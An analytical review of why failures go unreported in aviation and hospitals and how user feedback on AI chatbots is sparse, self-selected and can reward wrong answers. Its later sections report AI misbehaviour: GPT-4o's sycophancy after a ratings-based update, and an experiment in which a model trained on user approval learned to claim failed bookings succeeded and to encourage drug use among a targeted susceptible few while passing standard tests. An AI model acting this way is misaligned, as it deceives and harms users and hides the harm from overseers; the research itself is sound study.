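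The increase also did not fully last. Norman's average of 384 reports a month for 2022 is about 4,600 a year, little more than half the 2010 total. This suggests that a programme's first two years are a poor guide to how many reports it will produce later. It does not prove that controllers became less willing to report, because air traffic and forwarding arrangements may also have changed.

NASA gave flight attendants their own form in 1997, and the number of incidents in its database with a flight attendant's report rose from 61 that year to 388 in 1998. The form probably explains only part of the increase, because the count had already been rising, from 10 in 1995, and NASA was strongly encouraging such reports at the time. But flight attendants had been almost absent from the database for a decade, and they are now the second-largest group of reporters.

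### What pilots leave out

Pilots report more than anyone else, but they are also selective about what they report. *Pilots' Willingness to Report Aviation Incidents* (Haslbeck, Schmidt-Moll and Schubert, 2015) surveyed 86 pilots at one airline. For each of 35 kinds of event, the pilots said anonymously how many they had experienced in the past year and how many they had reported to the airline's safety department. The paper gives the unreported share for all events and for serious ones, defined as those whose consequences the crew had not fully contained. The table shows some of the kinds of event that pilots reported least and most.

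| Kind of event | Serious events | Not reported | All events | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong take-off data or calculation | 25 | 100% | 156 | 100% |
| Complacency, such as reading or using a phone in flight | 142 | 99% | 2,664 | over 99.9% |
| Departure from standard procedures | 140 | 97% | 2,707 | 99.9% |
| Unstable approach continued to landing | 32 | 97% | 103 | 99% |
| Fatigue, illness or stress | 338 | 96% | 687 | 98% |
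| Near miss on the ground | 9 | 33% | 18 | 67% |
| Too close to another aircraft | 12 | 25% | 34 | 74% |
| Unruly passengers | 24 | 17% | 108 | 81% |
| Bird strike | 36 | not calculated | 123 | 46% |

The pilots also reported the only runway incursion and the only runway excursion in the survey, though one event of each kind is too few to support a percentage.

Other people are likely to know about most of the events that pilots reported often. Cabin crew deal with unruly passengers, controllers can see when two aircraft come too close, and a bird strike may leave a dent. But a wrong take-off calculation that the crew catches in time may leave no trace outside the cockpit. Pilots may therefore report mainly what others would find out about anyway, although the researchers did not test this explanation. The airline may also have required pilots to report some kinds of event.

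The pilots counted 338 serious events involving fatigue, illness or stress and 12 in which aircraft came too close, a ratio of 28 to 1. Judging by the percentages, they reported 13 of the 338 and 9 of the 12, so the safety department would have seen two problems of similar size. Haslbeck and colleagues warn that an airline relying on such reports could underestimate the risk from fatigue and overestimate the risk of collisions.

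These figures depend on pilots' memories, which are not very reliable for routine events. Some pilots reported as many as 1,000 departures from standard procedures in a year, apparently by multiplying a guess of five per flight by their number of flights, while others reported none. NASA had similar trouble with a much larger survey of more than 29,000 pilots, conducted between 2001 and 2004 to measure how often safety incidents occurred. *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) reports that the National Research Council judged the results unfit for measuring rates or trends. The council's committee, in its report for the National Academies, found many of the event counts implausibly large and suggested that NASA could have asked pilots to check their logbooks. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2009), by the US Congress's audit office, assessed the survey's design more favorably but also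 found problems with sampling.

If pilots in the smaller survey exaggerated their counts of events, the unreported shares would be too high, but probably not by enough to overturn the survey's main finding. Suppose they overstated serious fatigue, illness and stress tenfold, so that only 34 of the 338 events were real. Since they reported 13, 62% would still have gone unreported, compared with 25% of the events in which aircraft came too close. The survey asked only about reports to the pilots' own airline, so it doesn't show whether a system like NASA's would have received reports of any of the 25 serious errors in take-off calculations.

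## Does fear of blame explain the silence, and does removing it help?

Pilots rarely report errors that only the crew could know about, and nurses tend not to report their colleagues' mistakes. A common explanation is that people fear a report could bring punishment or anger someone senior. If so, organisations should receive more reports once they adopt a *just culture*, a policy of not punishing honest mistakes that people report, while still punishing recklessness and deliberate violations. This is hard to test because a hospital ward that files few reports may have few problems.

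### Edmondson's eight hospital units

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) expected hospital units with better leadership and teamwork to make fewer drug errors. The study covered eight randomly chosen units from two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential reports from staff. Separately, 159 nurses, physicians and pharmacists filled in a survey about their units.

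Detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient-days, and the better-led units had higher rates. The correlation between a unit's error rate and its nurse manager's score for coaching was 0.74, where 1 means the two rankings of the units match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlations with ratings of a unit's performance and working relationships were almost the same.

Edmondson concluded that the number of detected errors depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them, and that willingness may matter more where errors have serious consequences. The details support this. Errors known only from voluntary reports correlated with coaching at 0.79, compared with 0.31 for errors that investigators also found in charts. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey, observed the units and ranked them by how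 openly staff discussed mistakes. That ranking closely matched the error rates, though one unit was clearly out of place. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient described feeling "on trial". Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* reports that managers in the more open units discussed their own mistakes with staff.

Eight units are too few to show how large the effect is. The correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true value anywhere from near zero to about 0.95, and the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could be chance. The survey item closest to fear of blame was whether a mistake "is held against you". Units where staff felt this less had more detected errors, but the correlation was only 0.44 and not statistically significant. Well-run teams may also notice more errors, which would raise their counts even if nobody was afraid. Edmondson acknowledges that the data cannot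 separate actual errors from detected ones. The study is a good reason not to treat a low count as proof of safety, but it does not measure how many reports fear suppresses.

### Blame in 5.9 million English reports

Howell and colleagues had far more data, with 5,879,954 reports that English hospitals filed between 2003 and 2013, and used those from 2011 to compare hospitals. Hospitals' reporting rates had almost no correlation (−0.01) with their death rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Howell and colleagues therefore advise regulators not to judge a hospital's safety by how much it reports. Death rates are also a crude measure of safety, so the result does not rule out a link between reporting and safety.

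They also compared reporting rates with answers to a national survey of staff.

| What staff said about their hospital | Correlation with reporting rate |
|---|---|
| It encourages reporting | 0.26 |
| It tells staff about incidents | 0.23 |
| It gives feedback on changes made after reports | 0.20 |
| It keeps reports confidential | 0.17 |
| It acts to prevent further incidents | 0.13 (not significant) |
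| It treats staff involved in incidents fairly | 0.07 (not significant) |
| It punishes people involved in incidents | −0.18 |

Both correlations are in the direction the fear explanation predicts, but they are weak. Squaring them shows that encouragement can account for about 7% of the variation in reporting, and punishment about 3%. With a correlation of −0.18, a guess that a hospital in the more punitive half is also in the lower half for reporting would be right about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The researchers also tested nine survey questions, which made it more likely that at least one would show a correlation by chance. Only the finding on encouragement survives a strict correction for this.

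Fear could still matter more than these figures suggest. Edmondson found large differences between units within the same hospitals, and a hospital-wide average would hide one ward where staff are afraid to speak up among several where they speak openly. It is also uncertain whether feedback increases reporting, since a hospital that receives many reports has more occasions to give feedback.

The English data provide less evidence about rank. The odds that a report concerned a death were about three times as high when a doctor filed it as when someone else did. Doctors may feel more responsible for deaths, or may not bother to report lesser harm. But only 16% of reports recorded the reporter's job, so the ratio could be quite different in the full set.

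### Rank

Anderson, Stephens and colleagues (2024), in *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians*, surveyed surgeons at one American teaching hospital. Of 116 invited, 39 replied, including 15 residents (doctors in training) and 24 attending physicians. Two-thirds of each group agreed a report feels as if it is "writing up" the person and not the problem. Residents were much less likely than attendings to think senior people were open to staff's safety concerns (20% against 67%). Nine of the 15 residents said staff did not feel comfortable speaking up when someone senior did something unsafe.

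Yet the residents were, if anything, more likely to report. Six of the 13 who answered had filed a report in the past year, compared with 7 of the 24 attendings. These numbers are tiny, but trainees also filed far more reports than attending physicians at the American children's hospital described earlier. In the two British hospitals, however, junior doctors reported especially little. Low rank evidently doesn't always stop people from reporting. It may affect which failures they report more than how many, and a senior colleague's mistakes may be the least likely to be reported.

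Nurses have less authority than doctors and file most reports, but they do not necessarily feel safe doing so. Mishali, Sheffer and Negev (2025), in *Challenges and dynamics in reporting medical device incidents*, interviewed 31 people in Israeli hospitals, device companies and the health ministry. One head nurse complained that only nurses report and that they "always take the fall". A senior risk manager said that staff fear their own manager's first reaction, and that even "I can't believe you did that" can make someone stop talking. Another nurse described getting an angry phone call from the head of department just after a night shift, and later telling the manager that such reactions deter people from reporting.

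Aircrew describe similar pressures. Bienefeld and Grote (2012), in *Silence That May Kill*, surveyed 1,751 of them and found that they had stayed silent in half of the situations that called for speaking up. First officers and pursers, who are each second to someone else on board, were silent most often. According to HuffPost, flight attendants mainly feared punishment, while first officers worried about being labelled troublemakers or damaging their relationship with the captain. Even some captains kept quiet to protect working relationships. A promise not to punish would do little for a first officer who mainly worries about getting along with the captain. Challenging a captain in flight is also different from filing a form afterwards, so the survey doesn't show how often failures go unreported.

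### Legal protection

Surveys of pilots in Europe and Australia offer a rough test of whether legal recognition of just culture reduces under-reporting. In *Australian Flight Crews’ Trust in Voluntary Reporting Systems and Just Culture Policies*, a survey of 270 pilots, the main reason for under-reporting was fear of reprisal from the employer. *The Impact of a Legally Defined Just Culture on Voluntary Reporting* compared Australian answers with those of 539 pilots in Europe, where the law recognises just culture. In Europe, 84% of pilots trusted their airline's just culture, and 33% said they had failed to report, or had under-reported, safety information. In Australia, the figures were 57% and 53%.

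We would expect this result if legal protection worked, but it is weak evidence that it does. The two groups fly for different airlines, with different managers, unions and disciplinary practices, and European pilots may have trusted their employers more even before the law existed. The pilots who chose to answer may not be typical of either place, and those who had met no problems had nothing to leave out. Surveying the same airlines before and after the law changed would be much more informative, especially alongside airlines in a country where it did not change. The researchers say the law's effect is unknown. Even with the law in place, a third of the European pilots held something back.

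Protection from blame probably matters most for the acts that are easiest to punish. *How Just Culture and Personal Goals Moderate the Positive Relation*, a study of 202 commercial pilots, measured fear and willingness to report different kinds of mistake. Willingness to report had a correlation with fear of −0.19 for errors in performing a task and −0.42 for rule violations. For task errors, it correlated more strongly with pilots' wish to improve things (0.42) than with fear. All of these figures come from self-reports, and a pilot who wants to look conscientious may exaggerate both the wish to improve things and the willingness to report.

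### Other reasons for silence

People can only be afraid to report something they have noticed, and in the inspector general's first study, administrators thought that staff had seen nothing reportable in most cases of harm. Surveys about fear miss these cases because nobody remembers deciding not to report them. Smit and Peddle (2025), in *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, reviewed 16 studies and found that some nurses saw near misses as a routine part of the job rather than as errors. Fear can also affect what nurses recognize as reportable, since a nurse who expects blame has a reason to see a complication as unavoidable.

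Among people who know something went wrong, fear is a common reason for silence but far from the only one. *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting* counted 748 mentions of barriers to reporting in 110 articles. Fear of consequences was the most common, with 161 mentions, followed by the reporting process, with 110. These counts measure how often the articles mention each barrier, which may not match how many reports it prevents.

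How researchers phrase the question also changes the answer. *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* studied 232 nurses who had not reported all their contacts with patients' blood or other body fluids. When they rated each possible reason separately, 45% gave fear of being blamed or judged careless one of the two highest ratings. When they had to choose the main reason, only 12.5% chose blame. The same share chose not knowing how or where to report, and 14% chose a process that was too long or complicated. The second question may understate fear, because nurses worried about promotion could choose a separate answer. Still, no single remedy would have addressed the main reason for most of these nurses.

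Time is probably the easiest of these obstacles to remove. In an Australian survey cited in *Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution of incidents*, more than half of doctors and more than 40% of nurses thought the form took too long or the incident was too trivial to report.

The belief that nothing will change is harder to shift. *Fear and Futility* (2023), from the National Guardian's Office, which supports people who raise concerns in England's health service, distinguishes this belief from fear by using two questions from the annual staff survey. They ask whether staff would feel secure raising a concern about unsafe clinical practice, and whether they are confident that their organisation would address it. In the 2025 survey of 729,423 staff, 71% would feel secure but only 55% were confident of action, according to the charity Patient Safety Learning, little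 changed from 72% and 57% in 2022. More staff therefore doubt that their organisation would act than doubt that they could speak up securely. But this doubt may not prevent more reports than fear does, because people can report without much hope, and fear may be a stronger deterrent for those who feel it.

Encouragement alone doesn't seem to remove either doubt. In the same survey, 86% of staff said their organisation encourages them to report errors, but 41% could not say that it would treat them fairly if they were involved in one.

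Anderson and colleagues describe a 2022 hospital study that gives better evidence on futility. A physician replied to each physician's report within a week, explaining what had been done about it, and physicians' share of all reports doubled. The study had a comparison group, which makes it more convincing than a survey of opinions, but a reply from a colleague may also have reassured physicians that they were not in trouble.

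People who work in aviation safety tend to agree that responding to reports matters. *Trusting the Process* (Pierobon, 2026) quotes John Goglia, a former member of America's accident investigation board, who thinks confidentiality matters less than organisations assume because colleagues can usually guess who filed a report. One major airline requires managers to give employees who raise a concern some answer by the end of the shift. These views are expert opinion, partly from people who run reporting systems.

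Surveys of hospital culture disagree on whether staff who fear punishment report less. *Baseline assessment of patient safety culture in public hospitals in Kuwait* linked fear of punishment to less frequent reporting. But in *Patient safety culture in a large teaching hospital in Riyadh*, staff who rated their hospital as less punitive, and better at giving feedback, reported fewer events. Perhaps the better-run departments in Riyadh had fewer events to report.

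### What anonymity achieves

If fear were the main obstacle, anonymous reporting should bring in many more reports. Taylor, Brownstein and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluation of an Anonymous System to Report Medical Errors in Pediatric Inpatients*, tested this in two units of a children's hospital in Seattle. For three months in 2003, doctors and nurses could click an icon on almost any computer in the units and describe an error without giving their name or job. The researchers compared these reports with ordinary incident reports from the same months of the previous four years.

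Reporting rose by 54% under the anonymous system, but only if reports of mislabelled laboratory samples are left out of the earlier figure. With them included, the rate barely changed, from 2.40 errors per 100 patient-days to 2.41. Without them, the earlier rate was 1.56. They made up a third of the older reports, and the hospital had been running a campaign to record them. Leaving them out seems reasonable, because laboratory staff had filed most of them and the anonymous system was for doctors and nurses.

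| | Anonymous rate divided by ordinary rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All errors, excluding mislabelled samples | 1.54 | 1.26 to 1.90 |
| Near misses | 3.10 | 1.91 to 4.98 |
| Errors that reached the patient | 1.32 | 1.05 to 1.67 |
| Serious errors | 1.61 | 0.91 to 2.76 |

Reports of near misses rose most. They included two tenfold overdoses of morphine that staff caught in time. Fear of blame ought to matter most for serious errors, but staff reported only 20 of them, too few to tell whether anonymity helped.

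Anonymity also came with a simpler form, publicity, and training that stressed the importance of reporting near misses. Taylor and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of anonymity from that of ease of reporting. They suspect that having enthusiastic safety staff on site may matter more than either. A cleaner test would give two groups the same form and training but ask only one for names.

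Even if anonymity produced the entire increase, most errors would still have gone unreported. If ordinary reports capture between 1% and 10% of errors, as earlier studies estimated, a 54% rise brings the share to between 1.5% and 15%. Anonymity also kept the reviewers from checking medical records when a description was unclear, because the reports did not name patients or staff.

### What each explanation predicts for AI

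Users, contractors paid to rate answers or test models, and developers' own staff all come across AI failures. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of silence among these groups.

| If the main cause is | Users | Contractors | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | hide failures that reveal their own conduct, such as using a chatbot against their employer's rules | hide failures that could cost them the next contract | hide failures in their own or their manager's work |
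| Not recognising failures | miss fluent but wrong answers | miss problems outside their instructions | stop noticing behaviour they see every day |
| Lack of time | report only when it takes a click or two | report less when paid by the task | report less before a launch |
| Futility | stop after a few reports without a reply | stop if they never hear what happened | stop after the company releases a model with problems they reported |

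Fear is unlikely to be the main reason most users stay silent, because the developer is not their boss and can do little to them. Anonymous reporting should therefore increase reports from contractors and staff much more than reports from users. If users' reports rose just as much, the likelier reason would be that the new form was easier to use. A developer could test whether people stay silent because they think reporting is pointless by replying in detail to a random half of those who send reports and counting how many in each half report again. Neither anonymity nor detailed replies would reveal errors that users don't notice, such as wrong medical answers they believe.

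Fear of blame may affect companies too. In Mishali and colleagues' interviews, hospital staff and device makers each tended to blame the other when the cause of an incident was unclear. One chief executive said that hospitals often avoid reporting when their own staff have misused a device, while a ministry official said that manufacturers almost always blame the staff. A hospital that uses an AI model for diagnosis would have the same reason to keep quiet if its doctors had ignored the instructions. The developer would then hear much less about failures caused by how people used the model than about failures that looked like the model's fault.

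## Which users tell developers about failures, and what happens when models learn from them?

Most chatbot users report nothing, even though they have little to fear from the developer and at least five ways to report a failure, often with one click.

| Route | What it records | Who tends to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Approval or disapproval, sometimes with a reason picked from a list | Frequent users |
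| Written comment | The problem in the user's own words | People with experience of AI tools |
| Abuse flag | The kind of harm the user thinks they saw | People who find a response offensive or dangerous |
| Rephrasing or correction in the conversation | What the user wanted instead | People who still hope for a usable answer |
| Support ticket | A fault in a business customer's product, often with technical details | Technical staff at companies that pay for access |

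Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey of 526 ChatGPT users in *Constraining Participation* (2024) supports the first two entries in the last column. The other three are expectations based on the effort and knowledge each route requires.

Each route also loses information. A thumbs-down doesn't explain what was wrong, and a correction mixes a complaint with a new instruction. Business customers probably open tickets more often when the model breaks their product than when it quietly misleads the product's users. At the time of the May 2023 survey, ChatGPT users could not change a rating after sending it, so someone who discovered an error a week later could not withdraw their approval. The guidelines for feedback forms in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) cover interfaces that let users edit or cancel a rating.

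### How much feedback users give

In *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), 372 developers had about 6,300 conversations over nine weeks with a coding assistant used inside Google. They rated something in about 120 of those conversations, or 2%, and rated 0.6% of individual turns. Users of Asta, an AI research tool, rate fewer than 2% of the reports it writes, according to *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026). For chatbots more generally, *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that 1–3% of users give this kind of feedback.

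How often users give feedback depends heavily on the setting. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that 31% of the users of a Meta chatbot rated at least one message in 2022, and 19% of conversations contained a rating. Those users had agreed to share their data, which probably made them more willing to give feedback than an engineer in the middle of a task. Asking users directly gets more feedback. In a small trial of an AI agent for analysing patients' genomes, researchers asked participants to rate every completed analysis and received 96 ratings for 111 conversations, according to *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026).

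Users comment on responses within the conversation more often than they press a rating button. Nam and colleagues used software to detect satisfaction or frustration in developers' messages and found it in about 8% of turns (about 7% negative and 1% positive), 13 times as many as had a rating. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a count that found feedback in just under 4% of about a million ChatGPT conversations. By contrast, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 109 conversations closely and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages in long conversations.

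These figures differ partly because the 109 conversations were atypical, since most came from a set in which earlier researchers had already found feedback. Software also misses feedback. The best automatic method that Liu, Zhang and Choi tried found only 36% of the feedback that human readers had found, and 39% of what it flagged was not feedback. A developer using that method would count about 40% too few cases.

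Developers also cannot treat silence as approval. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a small model that learns from users' reactions. Its scoring instructions class silence, sarcasm, and settling for an imperfect answer as unclear. Some dissatisfied users leave. At Google, developers whose messages to the assistant were more negative in one four-week period were slightly less likely to use it in the next.

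### Who gives it

Cooper and Zafiroglu found that daily users of ChatGPT were more likely than others to give thumbs ratings, and that people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments. The likelihood of commenting also varied by region. Younger respondents were more confident that they could judge the system, though age and gender made little difference to which kinds of feedback people gave. All these associations were weak, between 0.13 and 0.19 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

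The survey is a poor guide to users in general. The researchers recruited through social media, AI forums and a paid survey site, and 84% of respondents had given feedback. More than three-quarters were under 35, and about a fifth had worked in AI or a related field. The survey does offer some clues about why people stay silent. Among the 78 who had not given feedback, the most common reason was not knowing they could. Only 11% of those who had written a comment said OpenAI had followed up, so users could well doubt that reporting achieves anything, as hospital staff did.

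The users who wrote comments mostly wanted to contribute to AI development or improve the system for their own kind of task. Concern about social or ethical problems was the least common motive. A developer that relies on these comments will probably hear more about slow or inaccurate responses than about biased ones.

Public complaints also come from a narrow group. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) analyses 137,154 posts on a Reddit forum as a substitute for the feedback OpenAI keeps private, and notes that Reddit's users tend to be young, male, white and educated.

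Gaps between languages and countries are harder to assess, but they could be large. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They found local uses that OpenAI's standard categories did not separate, such as translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan and religious questions in Nigeria. Even if a Pakistani user reports a bad translation, the developer may file it in a category so broad that nobody sees a pattern.

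It is unclear whether paying subscribers rate more responses than other users, though they might, since they probably use the product more. Donated data could help answer such questions. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), researchers paid 300 people for their ChatGPT histories and asked about their backgrounds. Participants could also hand over a list of the responses they had rated, which would let researchers compare people who rate responses with those who don't.

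### Why a wrong answer can get the better rating

Users can only report failures they notice, and a wrong medical answer is much harder to notice than code that doesn't run. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 16 regular users of AI assistants and identified four barriers to good feedback, including difficulty verifying answers. Nam and colleagues warn that a correct answer may also frustrate a user who doesn't understand it.

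An experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared helpful assistants with unhelpful ones. Participants who received feedback on their answers rated the helpful assistants as more likeable and reliable. Participants without feedback showed no significant difference in those ratings, although they did rate the assistants differently on how persuasive and deceptive they seemed. They could also partly tell true answers from false ones. Assistants persuaded them 81% of the time when arguing for a true answer and 48% when arguing for a false one, which means false answers will still get a lot of approval.

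Suppose a chatbot can give two replies to people who ask whether they can stop taking a medicine. The correct reply tells them to keep taking it and see a doctor, which 300 out of 1,000 users dislike. The wrong reply tells them they can stop, and only 100 out of 1,000 notice the error. Pleased users give a thumbs-up 5% of the time, and displeased users give a thumbs-down 10% of the time.

| | Correct but unwelcome | Wrong but welcome |
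|---|---|---|
| Pleased users | 700 | 900 |
| Displeased users | 300 | 100 |
| Thumbs up | 35 | 45 |
| Thumbs down | 30 | 10 |
| Approval among ratings | 54% | 82% |

The wrong reply gets a much better rating than the correct one, and collecting more ratings would not change that. If every user rated, 90% would approve of the wrong reply and 70% of the correct one. The correct reply would rate higher if more than 300 users noticed the error, or if at least 39% of those who noticed gave a thumbs-down, about four times the rate among users who disliked the correct reply.

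Users' reactions to different topics fit this explanation. eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarises a study in which software judged users' satisfaction from their messages. Good interactions outnumbered bad ones by 7 to 1 when people were expressing themselves, but only by about 2 to 1 when they wanted technical help, where a bad answer is easier to detect. However, ChatGPT may have been worse at technical help. The measure is also not very reliable, since Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* reports that human labellers barely agreed on which interactions were good.

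### How ratings become a reward

Developers can use ratings to train a model as well as to find its faults. A typical process has four steps:

1. The developer collects rated responses, together with the conversations that led to them.
2. It trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which responses users will approve of.
3. The chatbot writes several responses to a prompt, and the reward model scores them.
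4. A training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

The developer repeats the last two steps with many prompts. Some methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the ratings. Either way, training rewards answers that users approve of, whether or not they are true.

Developers therefore combine user approval with other signals, such as scores for accuracy and safety. With a single main score, the total is:

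total reward = (1 − w) × main score + w × predicted approval

Here w is the weight on user approval, and 1 − w is the weight on the main score. Suppose a frank response has a main score of 0.8 and predicted approval of 0.5, while a flattering one has 0.7 and 0.8. The frank response scores higher when w is 0.2, by 0.74 to 0.72, but the flattering one scores higher when w is 0.3, by 0.73 to 0.71. The order changes when w passes 0.25, so a modest change in weights can alter which behaviour the training favours.

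Self-selection affects the second step because the reward model is trained only on choices from users who respond. Suppose a tenth of users are enthusiasts who respond to 10% of requests to choose between two answers, while everyone else responds to 1%. The enthusiasts then provide 53% of the choices. If 70% of them prefer the flattering answer and 60% of other users prefer the frank one, 57% of all users prefer the frank answer, but 56% of the choices the developer collects are for the flattering one. Weighting each group by its true size would correct the bias in this example, but it would not reveal errors that no group notices.

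### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI also thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because it can favour agreeable responses.

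OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares two versions in live use, the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though none explicitly named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to choose between these subjective doubts and the good test results, and it released the update.

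The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault because it measured thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. A model that has learned to win users' approval through flattery should do well on those measures. The expert testers judged the model partly against OpenAI's written principles for its behaviour, which may be why some of them sensed a problem.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, showed that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

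In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account on 2 May, it committed to testing for sycophancy before releases and to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when A/B results are good. OpenAI did not estimate in either account how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed, so the case is evidence that user ratings can help cause such a failure, but not that they would have caused this one alone.

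### Training on the approval of a susceptible few

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model learns mainly from users' approval. They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from users simulated by language models. In one set-up, the simulated users asked for help with a booking, and the booking tool returned an error that they could not see. They disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

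In another set-up, users described problems such as a temptation to take drugs, and some approved when the model encouraged them. The model learned to encourage these users even when they made up only 2% of the total. It identified them from details in the conversation and gave the other 98% appropriate advice, so it could gain approval from the 2% without losing the approval of the majority. The background descriptions of these few users hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the results held when the researchers removed these hints.

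A developer would find this failure very hard to detect from ratings, because the users who receive harmful advice give it a thumbs-up, and a change in 2% of conversations barely affects an average. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal it either, since the model's scores were no different after training with 2% susceptible users.

The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried worked only partly. Mixing in examples from safety training improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped more. In the booking set-up, however, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them.

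These experiments show that an average rating can rise while a small group of users gets much worse advice. They don't show how often this happens in real products, because the users were simulated, the largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, and developers normally combine user approval with other signals.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to classify more than 500,000 rated interactions between real users and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for conversations that could "disempower" users, for example by encouraging false beliefs or making personal decisions for them. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

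Approval was also above average when users had visibly adopted a false belief. It was well below average when users had acted or made judgements against their own values, and these conversations often included expressions of regret. Users thus seem to have penalised harm only when they recognised it. Part of the contrast comes from the method, because the software treated regret as a sign that users had gone against their values. The ratings also applied to whole conversations, so users may have been approving of something other than the harmful part.

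The researchers also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. Choosing the response it scored highest from as many as 32 candidates barely changed how often responses were disempowering. A reward model trained only on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would probably have favoured disempowering responses. Other training signals therefore seem to offset users' approval of these responses without reliably discouraging them.

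Between late 2024 and late 2025, potentially disempowering conversations became more common among those that users rated, but they may not have become more common overall. Sharma, McCain and colleagues suggest that as models improved, users may have had fewer ordinary mistakes to complain about, so other kinds of conversation would make up a larger share of the ratings. The researchers could not check this against unrated conversations because Anthropic keeps those for a shorter time. Users who rate conversations therefore also influence which ones remain available for study.

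### Learning from corrections

A correction contains more information than a thumbs-down, but researchers disagree about how well models can learn from it. Liu, Zhang and Choi took conversations in which users expressed dissatisfaction and had a stronger model rewrite the responses to address the complaints. They trained two small models on the rewritten responses and compared the results with training on responses the stronger model wrote from scratch. Using the complaints improved scores in three of four comparisons on a test of 80 short questions, but lowered them in all four comparisons on a test with longer and harder tasks.

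On a website where people compare chatbots, some users praised a model for answering harmful requests that it should have refused. A developer that trained on this praise would teach the model to answer more such requests.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that corrections are useful but the usual tests miss the benefit. They asked two models to improve flawed responses, with and without showing them the user's complaint.

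| | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |
| Deliberately damaged responses, larger model | 86% | 96% |
| Deliberately damaged responses, smaller model | 43% | 78% |

Liu, Zhang and Choi then took real cases in which only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem, and asked another model which revision was better. It chose the one that fixed the problem in 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller model's. Because the researchers also used models to score their results, they may have missed some improvements.

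The results for real complaints have weaknesses. The test measured whether a revision had addressed the complaint, which favours the model that had seen it, and complaints can be mistaken. Human checkers also agreed only weakly with the automatic verdicts on these cases, though they agreed well on the damaged responses, where the researchers knew the right answer. It therefore seems clear that models can use information in complaints to repair a response, but whether training on complaints makes a model better in general is still unsettled.

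Many complaints do not describe failures. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model judge whether each complaint from real users should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and the model judged that only 48% should. The rest included personal preferences, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan, which a user might mention only after asking for the recipe.

### What users find that testers miss

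The best argument for user feedback is scale. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If each had one conversation a week, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would happen 5,000 times a week. If users reported 2% of these, the developer would receive 100 reports, whereas a test with 10,000 prompts would probably miss the failure. Scale helps only with failures that users can recognise, but there are many of those.

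Users also do things that testers didn't plan for. OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons from the GPT-4o update was how many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The company had no test for sycophancy in place before release, and feedback from real use helped reveal the model's sycophancy within days.

User feedback can also improve models. According to Cooper and Zafiroglu, OpenAI used ChatGPT users' reports of false answers, along with other labelled data, to train reward models that made GPT-4 less likely to invent facts than its predecessor. Those users had noticed the errors, and their reports gave OpenAI specific responses to correct.

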